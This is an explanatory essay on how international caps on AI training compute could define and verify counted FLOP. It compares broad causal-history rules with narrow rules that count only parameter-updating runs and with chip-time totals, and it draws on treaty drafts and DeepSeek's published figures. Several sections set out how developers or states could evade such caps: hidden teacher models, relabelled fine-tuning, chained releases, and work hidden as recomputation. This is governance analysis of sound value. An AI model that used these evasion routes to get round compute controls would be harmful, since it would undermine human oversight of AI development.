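# Comprehensive versus verifiable definitions of capped training compute

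## What a training-compute cap counts and why the definition is disputed

A training-compute cap is an agreed limit on how much arithmetic may go into making an AI model, binding on states and the developers under them. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of real numbers as a computer stores them. (FLOP/s measures speed in operations per second.) The largest models take so many operations that people write the totals as powers of ten.

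No states have agreed to a cap yet, but drafts exist. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. A separate limit of 10^23 would apply to further training of existing models. They cite as precedent the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. They argue that a numerical limit prevents disputes over what vaguer wording means. Aguirre (2025), in the *Appendixes* to *Keep the Future Human*, sets the limit a thousand times higher, at 10^27 FLOP, and adds a limit on how fast a model runs.

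A compute cap limits arithmetic, although the worry is about what the finished model can do. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the group behind the 10^24 draft, would rather limit capabilities directly. But nobody knows a model's capabilities until it has been trained, which may be too late, whereas a FLOP limit can apply before the run starts. Developers have lately discussed another measure, pre-training loss, which is how badly a model predicts text at the end of its first stage of training. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this measure does not depend on the later stage of reinforcement learning. A limit on loss would therefore leave out later training altogether, though it would need no tally of FLOP.

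A compute cap prevents disputes only if both sides agree on what it counts. Even the unit is disputed. Chips can work with numbers stored in 8, 16 or 32 bits, and Scher and colleagues would count either the operations performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, would count every operation as one, whatever its precision. The bigger disagreement is over which activities to count.

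### What goes into a model

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that turn an input into an output. It takes in and produces text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all the computing consists of two operations. In a forward pass, the model takes in tokens and predicts the next one. In a backward pass, the computer calculates how to change each parameter to improve the prediction. Training requires both passes, while generating text requires only forward passes.

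Anyone counting training compute would work from a list of activities and the FLOP each one used.

| Line | What the computer is doing | Passes |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Predicting the next token across a huge body of text and adjusting the parameters to reduce the error | Forward and backward |
| Fine-tuning | Doing the same on a smaller set of chosen examples | Forward and backward |
| Reinforcement learning: rollouts | Writing answers, or taking sequences of actions, for scoring | Forward |
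| Reinforcement learning: reward models | Reading each rollout and giving it a score, with a separate model that needed training of its own | Forward, plus that earlier training |
| Reinforcement learning: updates | Adjusting the parameters so that high-scoring rollouts become more likely | Forward and backward |
| Synthetic data generation | Writing text, problems or worked solutions for a model to learn from | Forward |
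| Teacher models | Training one model, often a larger one, then producing outputs for another to imitate | Forward and backward, then forward |
| Discarded experiments | Training models that nobody keeps, to test an idea or predict how a larger run will go | Mostly forward and backward |
| Serving users | Writing answers for customers | Forward |

These categories are hard to separate in practice. Erben and colleagues describe one stage in the making of Tülu 405B, an open model whose developers published their method. The developers sent a set of prompts to a pool of outside models and to their own partly trained model. Another model graded the answers, and the developers arranged some of them in pairs, one better and one worse. A frozen copy of their own model then computed how likely it would have been to write each answer. Finally, the developers trained on the pairs, which was the only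 step that changed any parameters. Erben and colleagues would count this last step. They would also count the frozen copy's computation, because its results are useless to anyone training a different model. They would leave out the answers and the grades, which another developer could reuse. Someone else could reasonably draw the line one step earlier or later.

Rules written so far differ on what counts as training compute. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, written with policy staff at Google DeepMind, notes that the European Union's AI Act includes synthetic data generation, while the American executive order of 2023, since revoked, did not. According to the same source, current rules usually count a student model's training run but not its teacher's. Aguirre's proposal counts the teacher and data preparation, but not trial models that people examined and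 discarded.

Developers also have no common accounting practice that would settle the definition. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, says that companies keep their financial accounts under shared principles that let an outsider compare them, but that no generally accepted equivalent exists for compute. It adds that developers who report a final training figure usually leave out the runs that came before. A small example of the lack of a shared standard came in December 2026, when Anthropic disclosed that most of the models it had released that year took no more than 10^26 FLOP. *backslashN's Shortform*, a forum post (backslashN, 2026), recounts that it took a further clarification on Twitter to establish that the figure includes reinforcement learning and the rest of post-training (everything after the first stage). A figure with that scope could still omit the compute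 used for a teacher model or a purchased dataset.

### Two ways to measure it

One way to estimate training compute starts from the hardware:

FLOP = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilization × time

Utilization is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. It is well below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or for an earlier step to finish. Erben and colleagues give 20% to 60% as the usual range for training language models.

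The largest cluster that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored has 16 Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 performs at most about 990 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic and about twice that, 1.98 × 10^15, in 8-bit. At 50% utilization in 8-bit, 16 chips perform 16 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 0.5, or about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s. At that speed, 10^22 FLOP takes about 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days. Reaching 10^24 FLOP would take two years, which is much of the reason for setting the limit at 16 chips.

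The other way starts from the model. A forward pass costs about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, and a backward pass costs about twice as much, so learning from one token costs about 6 FLOP per parameter:

FLOP = 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model with 5 × 10^11 parameters (500 billion) that trains on 2 × 10^13 tokens (20 trillion) therefore takes 6 × 5 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^25 FLOP. For models that use only some of their parameters for any given token, the formula includes only the active parameters.

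Generating text requires no backward pass, so it takes only about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, or 10^12 FLOP per token for the same model. Generating as many tokens as the model was trained on would take 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a third of the training compute, and a developer can generate as many tokens as it likes.

The two methods usually agree to within a factor of two, but they require very different information. The hardware formula requires knowing how many chips a building holds, how fast they are, how busy they were and for how long. It covers every kind of work done on those chips, whatever the technique, but for the same reason, Erben and colleagues observe, it cannot be used to trace where particular FLOP went. It also misses work on machines that the developer does not control, as when a developer pays for the outputs of another company's model. The model-size formula can be used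 to assign FLOP to each line separately, but it requires the number of parameters and the amount of training data, which developers guard as trade secrets. An outsider therefore has the best chance of checking the total, and dividing that total into lines depends largely on what the developer chooses to reveal.

### Comprehensive and verifiable

A counting rule is comprehensive to the extent that it includes all the computation that contributed to a model. It is verifiable if a distrustful party can use the access the agreement gives it to confirm or refute the count in time to act. Proof of a breach is much less useful once the model exists and copies have spread.

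Comprehensiveness and verifiability are separate properties, and a rule can do well or badly on each. Exempting training meant to make models safer would make a rule less comprehensive and also harder to check, because, as Erben and colleagues warn, it is often difficult to tell safety techniques from those that add capability. At the other extreme, an agreement could cap the chip-time total, meaning all computation done in a developer's facilities, whatever the work was. That would leave out little of what the developer did on its own chips, and inspectors could check it against the hardware, but it would also count the computation used to answer customers' questions.

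A rule is hard to apply if it is meant to count everything that helped make the model and nothing else. When a model writes out the solution to a mathematics problem, the chips load the parameters, run a forward pass, pick a token, and repeat until the solution is done. They do this whether a student asked the question through a paid service, the developer wants ten million worked solutions as training material, or the solution is a rollout that a reward model is about to score. The prompts and scheduling may differ somewhat, but the main difference is where the text goes afterwards, which is a fact about the developer's files and intentions more than about the chips.

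Dean and Larsen (2026) run into this problem in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* when designing a public account of everything an AI company's chips do. Within the category for serving customers, they have to separate out the work whose output is used in training, either directly or after paraphrasing. In their hypothetical example, that work takes 2% of the company's compute. To identify it, the company has to record whether each piece of customer work feeds into training. Measuring the chips would not reveal this. The classification can also change, because a company may store this month's conversations and decide next year to train on them, which would make the computation that produced them part of training a model.

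The difference between training and generating text is easier to observe. Scher and colleagues note that, with the methods of 2025, training needed much faster connections between chips than generation did. This helps an inspector determine whether a building is being used to train a model at all, but it helps much less in determining which generated text was used as training data. Counting only the runs that change parameters avoids that problem, but leaves out work that may have made the model better.

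### A reporting threshold and a cap between rivals

Most existing rules about training compute are thresholds in domestic law, which can work even if they are fairly vague. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have high-impact capabilities. Its provider must notify the Commission, evaluate the model and report serious incidents, among other duties. Heim and Koessler (2024), in a paper also titled *Training Compute Thresholds*, say that such thresholds should be used to identify models that deserve a closer look, with further action depending on what that look finds.

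If the count is wrong, a company does unnecessary paperwork or a model escapes notice for a while. The Commission can still designate a model that falls below the threshold. Erben and colleagues therefore accept imprecise estimates. They say that doubling an estimate from 2 × 10^25 to 4 × 10^25 makes little difference when thresholds are a factor of ten apart, and they would let developers skip detailed tracking of operations that together make up less than 20% of the total.

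A cap is different because developers have a reason to train right up to it. Suppose the limit is 10^24 FLOP and a developer stops at 9 × 10^23 by its own count. If a rival state's inspectors add 20% for data generation, their total is 1.08 × 10^24, which would put the developer's government in breach of a treaty. This dispute can arise without either side lying, from an omission that Erben and colleagues would accept under the AI Act.

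The error can lead to a false accusation or an undetected breach, and both are serious. A false accusation is serious because, in the draft by Scher and colleagues, parties assume that any unauthorized AI development over the limits aims to create artificial superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The response can escalate from sanctions to disrupting the offender's AI work, and the draft includes a dispute process to minimize unnecessary "Protective Actions". In an undetected breach, one side builds AI that the parties agreed not to build while its declared figures stay below the limit. The parties would also interpret ambiguous evidence with suspicion. Scher and colleagues expect each of the two leading powers to assume that the other is hiding chips.

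Three positions have formed in response. A broad definition counts all or most of the computation that contributed to a model, including data generation, teacher models and inference (running a model to produce output) used in training. A narrow definition counts only the runs that change a model's parameters, on the ground that a cap should rest on what inspectors can confirm. A mixed ledger lists the activities separately, and inspectors confirm the entries they can. For the others, the agreement relies on the developer's declaration, applies an agreed default formula to something inspectors can observe, or leaves the entry out.

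## The case for counting everything that went into a model

The argument for a broad definition is that, once a cap is in force, developers will move compute into whatever the negotiators left out, however sensible the omission looked at the time. A developer that has reached the limit can keep improving its model if some useful activity does not count. For example, if the rule leaves out data generation, the developer can train for fewer steps and use the saved FLOP to have another model write better training material. Its counted compute goes down, and its model may be no worse.

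In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) describe several ways developers could avoid American and European thresholds. A developer could train a large model above the threshold, never release it, and use its outputs to train a smaller model that stays below. In the data they present, the best models trained from a teacher match ordinary ones with 60% less compute. They estimate that the saving could be up to tenfold, but this figure is rougher and depends partly on how much smaller students can be than their teachers. A developer could also take a model below the threshold, keep training it, and call the extra training fine-tuning. They would count fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of the original compute, because smaller amounts rarely add general capabilities. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, that exemption would let a developer train up to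 the limit and then add almost 1.5 × 10^23 more.

A rule that lists today's activities also goes out of date quickly. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes how reinforcement learning alone raised a model's score on a mathematics competition from 15.6% to 77.9%. A rule that covered only pre-training would not have counted that stage. Developers' own figures can have the same gap. The compute estimate in *Limite 1B* (2026), a report on a small model, includes pre-training, learning from a teacher model and fine-tuning, but not reinforcement learning.

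A broad definition does not need amending when a new technique arrives, but it does not make FLOP a better measure of capability. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning run took about 4% as many chip-hours as the pre-training before it, so counting it would have barely raised the total.

### Three versions of the broad rule

The widest definition is in "Compute Thresholds", David A. Dalrymple's proposed rules on the AI Alignment Forum's *Compute Governance* page. Dalrymple proposes two limits. Inspectors must oversee any run above the lower limit while it happens, and runs above the higher limit are forbidden by default. Both limits apply to all the computation in a run's causal history, back to September 2021. This includes the computation that went into any base model (the pre-trained model from which fine-tuning starts) and any model that may have written some of the training data. The count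 is recursive, so if model A wrote data for model B, and B wrote data for model C, then A's training is part of C's count.

A developer can avoid this tracing by using only random numbers and material that provably existed before September 2021 as inputs to the run, joined in random order. The random order presumably stops anyone from encoding later results in the arrangement of old text. In September 2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT, AI had written little of the text on the web. Dalrymple leaves verification of the count to future work and mentions cryptographic proofs as the means.

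In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) proposes capping the total compute behind any output of an AI model, including the compute used to train the model and to run it. The *Appendixes* define that total with a "compute causal graph". For an output O, the graph contains every digital computation that could have changed O if its result had been different. A computation is left out only if there is a clear reason to believe that O did not depend on it. A model's training compute is the total in the graph whose output is the trained network. The graph extends back through any AI-written material and stops where a person has significantly changed the input. If a model drafts a textbook, the compute used for the draft does not count if a physicist rewrites it, but presumably does if the physicist only corrects the spelling.

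Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, start from what the developer spent, whether or not it influenced the final model. They propose seven principles:

1. Count all the compute and technical costs that the developer expends on the project.
2. Leave out what others spent on open resources that the developer obtained for free.
3. Leave out work done only to reduce risks to society, provided it does not also make the model more capable.
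4. Accept reasonable estimates where precise figures are not practically attainable.
5. Require an itemized report that auditors can check, with a justification for each estimate and exemption.
6. Set separate thresholds for cost and compute, either of which triggers the rules.
7. Update the thresholds and accounting standards regularly.

The first principle counts arithmetic that the model did not strictly need, such as multiplying by zero, as well as the compute used to make datasets, train teacher models and train versions that the developer rejected. Casper and colleagues argue against guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that would count only end-to-end training and leave out discarded branches. They wrote for domestic regulators, without a specific law in mind, and did not discuss using their principles in a treaty.

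### Where the three disagree

| | Dalrymple | Aguirre | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discarded trials | No explicit rule | Left out if a person chose to discard them | Counted |
| Free models and data from others | Counted, back to September 2021 | Counted, back to the last significant human change | Left out |
| Work done only for safety | No exemption | No exemption | Left out |

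Suppose a developer trains twenty candidate models and keeps the best. Leaving out the other nineteen fits poorly with the definition of the causal graph, because a different result from any of them could have changed which model the developer kept. It also makes the count depend on a formality, since the nineteen would seem to count if a program picks the winner, but do not if an employee picks the same model from the same scores. Casper and colleagues count all twenty, which is harder to game.

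Their exemption for open resources is easier to abuse. They exempt these resources because the history of a freely available model is often impossible to reconstruct, and because anyone can already use what the model offers. But a developer could publish its own half-finished model and then treat it as free, so they suggest still counting anything the same developer released within, for example, the previous six months. Companies in a formal partnership would count as one developer.

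That may be enough for a national regulator, but five companies in one country could take turns training a model without any contract between them. The first trains it with almost 10^24 FLOP and publishes it, the next adds almost 10^24 more and publishes the result, and so on. Each company stays within the limit, but the last model has been trained with nearly 5 × 10^24 FLOP in total. Dalrymple and Aguirre would count the whole chain. The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues has a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training, so each later company could add only about a tenth as much. Casper and colleagues mention a similar two-part threshold in a failed California bill, but leave the question open.

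### What DeepSeek-V3 cost

Casper and colleagues' main example of a misleadingly narrow count is DeepSeek-V3, a model from December 2024. DeepSeek reported a training cost of less than $6 million. But V3 had learned partly from a stronger teacher model, DeepSeek-R1, and the reported figure left out R1's cost, which DeepSeek had not yet published. Casper and colleagues conclude that the real cost was much greater than $6 million.

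DeepSeek's papers confirm the omission, but R1's own training cost little. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives a training total of 2.788 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour), or $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. DeepSeek acknowledges that this excludes earlier research and trial experiments. Its caveat does not mention teacher models, although the same report names several: an internal version of R1, specialist models for areas such as code and mathematics, and the older DeepSeek-V2.5.

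A revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* later reported that training R1 took 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000. The figure is so low because DeepSeek built R1 on V3-Base, the same pre-trained model that became V3. Most of the compute behind R1, the teacher, was therefore already included in the total for V3, the student, and adding the full histories of both models would count it twice.

| What the count includes | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
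|---|---|---|
| V3 as reported | 2,788,000 | $5.58 million |
| V3 plus R1's own training | 2,935,000 | $5.87 million |
| V3 plus R1 and its base model, with the base counted twice | 5,718,000 | $11.44 million |

The full cost could still be far above $6 million. The published R1 figure may not describe the internal version that was used to train V3, and it leaves out preparatory experiments on a smaller model. DeepSeek's totals also don't separate out the specialist models, V2.5 or the earlier research. But if the full cost was much higher, R1's own training is probably not the main reason.

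The two models also show how complicated a causal history can get. V3 learned from R1, while R1 learned from examples prepared for V3 and from text that V3 had edited. A ledger organized by model name would therefore be circular. Organizing it by dated runs would avoid this, because each run could draw only on earlier ones.

### A teacher with ten students

A causal graph is a set, so it contains each computation once, however many paths lead from it to the model. V3-Base's training compute is therefore counted only once. This does not settle how to count a teacher's compute when ten different models learn from it.

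Take as the teacher the 500-billion-parameter model from the previous section, which took 6 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Each student has 50 billion parameters and trains on 2 trillion tokens, and the teacher reads and scores every token. *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (2026), a study of small language models, has a formula for the cost of such a run:

C = 6 × N_s × D + 2 × N_t × D + 2 × N_s × D_gen

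Here N_s and N_t are the student's and teacher's parameter counts, D is the number of training tokens, and D_gen is the number of tokens the student generates for its own training (zero in this example). The student's training takes 6 × 10^23 FLOP and the teacher's scoring takes 2 × 10^24, for a total of 2.6 × 10^24. The formula leaves out the teacher's training. That is reasonable for researchers reporting how much compute their experiments used, but a cap that used this formula would allow the trick with the unreleased teacher.

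If the rule includes the teacher's training, each student's count is 6.26 × 10^25 FLOP. The ten counts add up to 6.26 × 10^26, although the chips performed only 8.6 × 10^25. Including the teacher's training in every count is correct if the cap applies to each model separately, because that training contributed to each student. But an inspector who adds up the counts to compare them with the chip-time total would count the teacher's training ten times. To avoid this, the ledger would have to list that training once and have each student's entry refer to that line.

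Another option is to divide the teacher's training equally among its students, which gives 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP each. The counts then add up to the compute the chips performed. However, the first student's count would depend on how many others followed, and a developer could lower it by training a few unneeded students using little compute.

### Who could trace the history, and how far back

DeepSeek trained V3-Base on web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add synthetic data, but it noticed that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Under Dalrymple's rule, the compute used to train those models counts toward V3's total, and DeepSeek had no way of knowing how much that was.

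A strict reading of a recursive rule would count a teacher model's full training compute toward any student trained on even one of its answers, however little the student learned from it. Pistillo and Villalobos report that around 20 models appeared to exceed 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024. Any new model trained on text from one of them would exceed a cap of 10^24 FLOP before its own training compute was counted, so developers could hardly use a recent copy of the web. Casper and colleagues avoid the problem by exempting what a developer gets for free.

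The cut-off at a significant human change would help in some cases, but somebody has to decide what is significant. To prepare data for R1, DeepSeek had people rewrite reasoning from an earlier model, R1-Zero, in a more natural style. A language model then rewrote further examples in the same way, and people checked those. If both the rewriting and the checking are significant changes, the 101,000 GPU-hours spent on R1-Zero are excluded from R1's total of 147,000, but if the checking is not significant, they all count.

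Supporters of a broad rule accept that developers often cannot trace compute exactly. Casper and colleagues note that a developer who buys answers from another company's model will often not know how much compute produced them. They would let the developer estimate the amount from context and the market price of compute, much as financial accountants estimate the fair value of an asset. The itemized report would explain each estimate. The separate cost threshold also helps, because a purchase leaves an invoice even when the FLOP are unknown. Aguirre would begin with documented good-faith estimates every quarter and tighten the standard over time, until each model output carried a cryptographic certificate of its total FLOP.

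These answers work well for a national regulator, which can usually demand the records behind an estimate and penalize a company that falsifies them. It can also publish methods and acceptable margins of error, as Casper and colleagues recommend.

### Exemptions that rest on intent

Exempting safety work is attractive because a developer near its limit should not have to choose between a safer model and a more capable one. Casper and colleagues would exempt an activity only if it reduces risks without adding capability, and they would ask the developer for a rigorous justification that an auditor can examine. They admit that developers sometimes present capability work as safety work.

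R1's final stage of reinforcement learning shows how hard the test is to apply. DeepSeek used a single run to reward correct reasoning, helpful answers and harmless ones. The model's scores on two benchmarks of how well it answers users rose by 17% and 25%, so the run fails the test even though part of its purpose was safety. DeepSeek also trained a separate model to recognize unsafe answers, using 106,000 labeled prompts, and that work has a better claim to passing. But when one run mixes safety with other training, an auditor must rely on the developer's explanation of how many FLOP went to safety.

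A fixed allowance would be easier to check. Dalrymple would reserve a set fraction of a run's compute budget for inspectors' evaluations. Negotiators could treat safety work the same way, by adding a set percentage to the cap and letting developers use it as they liked. Some developers would spend it on capability, but negotiators would know in advance how much compute could be used that way.

### When the auditor is a rival state

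Some of these objections weaken once the parties agree on conventions. Double counting is not a problem if each run appears once in the ledger and once in the history of any model that depends on it. Recursion can stop at a date or a purchase, but not safely at a "significant" human change, because rivals would argue over what counts as significant. Aguirre himself wants the limits to be as unambiguous as possible.

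The exemptions are harder to keep in a treaty. A rival has no reason to accept a developer's account of its own motives, and a government can arrange for its companies to share open models without a formal partnership. A treaty based on the rule Casper and colleagues propose would probably have to drop the safety exemption and count open models, at least those released after the agreement began.

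Estimates also become weaker evidence when the auditor comes from a rival state. The auditor would have only the access that the agreement provides, and the invoices might come from companies under the same government as the developer. The auditor could question the items in an itemized report, but a secret teacher model would not be listed there.

Monitoring the chips does not fill this gap, because different kinds of AI work look similar at the chip level. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that the operator show that most of its chip time went to permitted work, leaving too little for a violation.

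Counting the compute a developer used fits this approach much better than counting all the compute in a model's causal history. Computation on a developer's own chips happens in known places over a known period, while a causal history can pass through other companies, other countries and earlier years. Counting unnecessary arithmetic also helps. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that an operator could hide forbidden work in the difference between what the chips did and what the declared job required. If every operation counts, an operator gains less by passing off extra work as overhead.

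The most serious objection is that the broad rule can also be gamed. If nobody can verify a category of compute, a dishonest state can move work into it and understate the amount, just as it could move work into a category the rule excluded. An honest state would count the same work in full and have less of its cap left for training. The reply is that a false declaration would still breach the rule, and an employee or a leaked document might expose it, whereas moving work into an excluded category would not be a breach at all.

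## The case for counting only what inspectors can confirm

A rule that nobody can check can put an honest developer at a large disadvantage. Suppose developers in two rival states each have a cap of 10^24 FLOP, and each uses 3 × 10^23 to generate training data. Under a rule that counts this compute, the honest developer declares it and trains with the remaining 7 × 10^23, while the other declares nothing and trains with the full 10^24, which is 43% more. Even a government that intended to comply would be tempted to cheat, because it would know that its rival could do so undetected.

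If the rule leaves out data generation, both developers can train with 10^24 FLOP. Total compute is higher than the negotiators wanted, but neither side gains by lying about its data. The negotiators could lower the cap to 7 × 10^23 to allow for the data generation they expect, although a developer might respond by generating more data.

A rule that inspectors can't check also leads to disputes that no evidence can settle. Suppose inspectors find a trillion tokens of AI-written text in a training set. The developer says a small model wrote them. A rival suspects that the model was a hundred times larger, or that it wrote ten trillion tokens and the developer kept the best tenth. The surviving text may look much the same in each case. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the accused state would have five days to explain itself, after which the accuser could ask for an inspection.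 Inspectors could count the chips in the building but not the tokens that the developer deleted months earlier.

These disputes would make the rest of the treaty harder to run. The draft allows at most 20 short-notice inspections a year in any one country, and an inspection used to investigate deleted text can't be used to check a suspected secret data center. A government that believes its rival is lying about data generation will probably doubt the rival's chip register too. And a government that wants an excuse to leave the treaty could make an accusation that nobody can disprove.

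Vague wording causes similar trouble. Miotti and Wasil's earlier draft, *an international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, sets limits of 10^24 and 10^21 FLOP on the compute "required to develop" an AI system, without a rule for what that includes. It defines compute as the resources used to train, validate, deploy and run AI, which suggests a broad count. But it defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, while developers now do much of their training in 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic. Read literally, the cap would hardly apply to those runs.

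### What the MIRI draft counts

In November 2025, MIRI's Technical Governance Team published the fullest treaty text that uses a narrow count. Scher and colleagues define a training run in the draft as any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters. Their examples include pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, large searches over training settings that update parameters, and iterative self-play, in which a model improves by competing with itself. The draft has three limits.

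| Limit | What it applies to | Effect above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | Any training run | Prohibition |
| 10^23 FLOP | Post-training runs, including any further training of models older than the agreement | Prohibition |
| 10^22 FLOP | Any training run | Advance report, approval and monitoring |

The limit on post-training addresses models that already exist. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and had released the parameters of many of them. A treaty cannot take back released parameters, but it can prohibit large modifications to them. MIRI's May 2026 *Summary* of the agreement keeps all three limits.

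The count excludes compute used to generate data separately from training. A developer that runs a finished model to write ten trillion tokens is not optimizing any parameters, so that work is not part of a training run. Training a teacher model is a separate run with its own limit and does not add to the student's count. New teachers would therefore have to stay below 10^24 FLOP, but the draft lets people keep using older models that exceed that limit. A developer could use a 10^26 FLOP model trained before the agreement to generate training data for a new model that stays within the cap.

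The draft does not specify whether rollouts count. The natural reading is that they do, because the draft lists reinforcement learning among training runs, and reinforcement learning includes producing rollouts. The mention of self-play supports this reading, since much of the computation in self-play goes into playing the games. But a developer could argue that only the updates optimize parameters, and that rollouts are data generation.

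The choice of definition can determine whether a training run is legal. Suppose the updates in a post-training run take 8 × 10^22 FLOP, and the model trains once on every token it generates. Generating a token takes about a third as much compute as training on it, so the rollouts take roughly another 2.7 × 10^22 FLOP. The run is within the limit of 10^23 FLOP if only the updates count, but about 7% over it if the rollouts count too.

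It is also unclear whether successive runs count toward the same limit. The articles limit each run, while the commentary describes the limits as applying to all the operations used to train an AI. If each run has its own allowance, a developer could give an old model five post-training runs of 9 × 10^22 FLOP without exceeding the limit. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* acknowledges that FLOP accounting still has technical ambiguities, and that the effect of post-training and inference compute is uncertain. Negotiators could settle both questions with a sentence each, which is an advantage over a line that inspectors could not check however well it was worded.

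### What the other clauses do

The draft regulates data generation even without counting its compute. It lists data generation, along with data curation and training algorithms, among the "methods used to create frontier models", and training runs above 10^22 FLOP may use only techniques on an approved list. Before such a run starts, the developer must submit its code, its data and an estimate of the FLOP, and MIRI explains that both American and Chinese inspectors on site must approve the run. They could reject an unfamiliar way of generating data, however little compute it used. But the developer can apparently use an approved method as much as it likes.

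Verification relies mainly on the clauses about chips. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s must be in a declared facility, and each state must update its register of these clusters at least every 90 days. Inspectors continuously verify total chip use. If they cannot get enough assurance that the chips are not doing prohibited work, the operator must switch them off. This helps when evidence is ambiguous, because inspectors do not have to prove a violation first.

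The draft also restricts research that would greatly reduce the compute needed for advanced AI, as well as training methods "specifically optimized to evade" the FLOP limits. A new way of replacing training with data generation might fall under either. Verification here would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence, and Scher and colleagues expect it to be complex and to need continual revision. They estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 researchers, so tracking many of them may be feasible, but this is much less certain than counting chips.

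Counting only what inspectors can confirm would remove part of MIRI's own treaty. There is still a case for treating research bans differently from FLOP counts. One leaked document can show that a laboratory worked on a banned method, whereas proving that a developer understated its data generation requires knowing roughly how many FLOP that generation used.

Inspectors would also get some evidence from finished models. The treaty's technical body could test models trained within the limits and use the results to revise those limits. If developers were gaining a lot from uncounted work, their models should be more capable than expected from their declared FLOP. This evidence would come only after a model had been trained, but in an emergency the body's director could immediately lower the limits for 30 days. Keeping them lower would require the approval of both the United States and China.

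MIRI's 2026 amendment to the draft illustrates why a definition should rest on something inspectors can observe. The original text already covered chips that work together over a network, wherever they are, but the owner of many small clusters could deny that they were working together. As MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) puts it, "forbidden things aren't necessarily enforceable". The new definition also covers any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s. An inspector can check a cluster's memory without knowing what its owner intended. MIRI estimates that the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a very large model on scattered, unregistered chips.

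MIRI chose low limits because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs, and it gave that uncertainty more weight than ease of checking. It considers a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips much easier to notice than one of 10^24 on 1,000, and admits that inspectors probably cannot reliably find clusters as small as 16 H100s. A commenter on the forum copy of MIRI's post replied that enforceability should be a central consideration. If 10^20 FLOP were enough to build superintelligence, they wrote, a limit that low would be very impractical to enforce, and the plan should not depend on one.

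### A narrow count for a different reason

The Frontier Model Forum also recommends a narrow count, but its aim is to keep safety requirements proportionate to what a model can do. Its 2024 *Issue Brief* excludes discarded versions of a model because the final model does not explicitly include information from them. It also excludes recomputation, which means repeating calculations to save memory, because this does not make the model more capable.

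The Forum's method leaves out repeated work, which is reasonable for a company deciding which safety measures apply but makes the count harder for a rival to check. If the chips repeat the whole forward pass, training takes about 8 FLOP per parameter for each token instead of 6. A run that a developer reports as 9 × 10^23 FLOP therefore takes 1.2 × 10^24 operations on the chips. Under a cap of 10^24, the run is legal by the Forum's method, but an inspector who measures the hardware sees an apparent violation and has to establish how much of the work was repetition. The MIRI draft appears to avoid this problem by counting all the operations performed.

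The Frontier Model Forum also accepts approximations that change the total by less than 5%. Under MIRI's cap, that margin could be almost 5 × 10^22 FLOP, nearly five times the size of the smallest run that inspectors have to monitor.

The brief also accepts a much cruder method, multiplying chip-days by the chip's peak speed. This automatically includes recomputation, but it overstates the work done. At the usual utilization of 20% to 60%, the estimate is 1.7 to 5 times the actual amount. For a cap between rivals, that error may be acceptable because both sides can calculate the figure for themselves.

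### Capping the chip-time total

The crude method could be the basis for a different cap, on total chip-time. Inspectors would not have to sort rollouts from customer conversations or decide which experiments contributed to a model. If they assumed that the chips always ran at peak speed, they would not need to measure utilization either.

Total chip-time is the easiest quantity to check and also the most inclusive. It covers data generation, teacher models, discarded trials and recomputation, as long as they happen on declared chips during the capped period. If the cap applies to every facility in a state, the total also covers data that one company buys from another, because the work counts toward the seller's total. It does not cover compute from earlier years or undeclared chips. A yearly limit would let a developer spread one model's training over several years, so it would restrict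 the pace of development more than the size of any one model.

Other proposals use the total mainly as a check on something else. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes receipts for each job that a data center runs. The operator would use them to show that no job contributed to a forbidden training run and that the jobs' FLOP add up to the data center's full capacity. Enforcing a cap on the total would require knowing only the capacity. In Aguirre's *Appendixes*, the owners of AI hardware report all the computation done on it, and eventually the hardware reports directly to an international agency. These reports would include the chip-time total, but Aguirre's limits apply to other quantities.

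The large drawback is that this cap also restricts serving users. At peak 8-bit speed, 16 H100s perform 3.2 × 10^16 operations a second, or about 10^24 a year. A developer capped at 10^24 FLOP a year could therefore keep only 16 H100s running. The 500-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples could process a trillion tokens with that much compute. That would give a million users about 2,700 tokens a day each, with nothing left for training.

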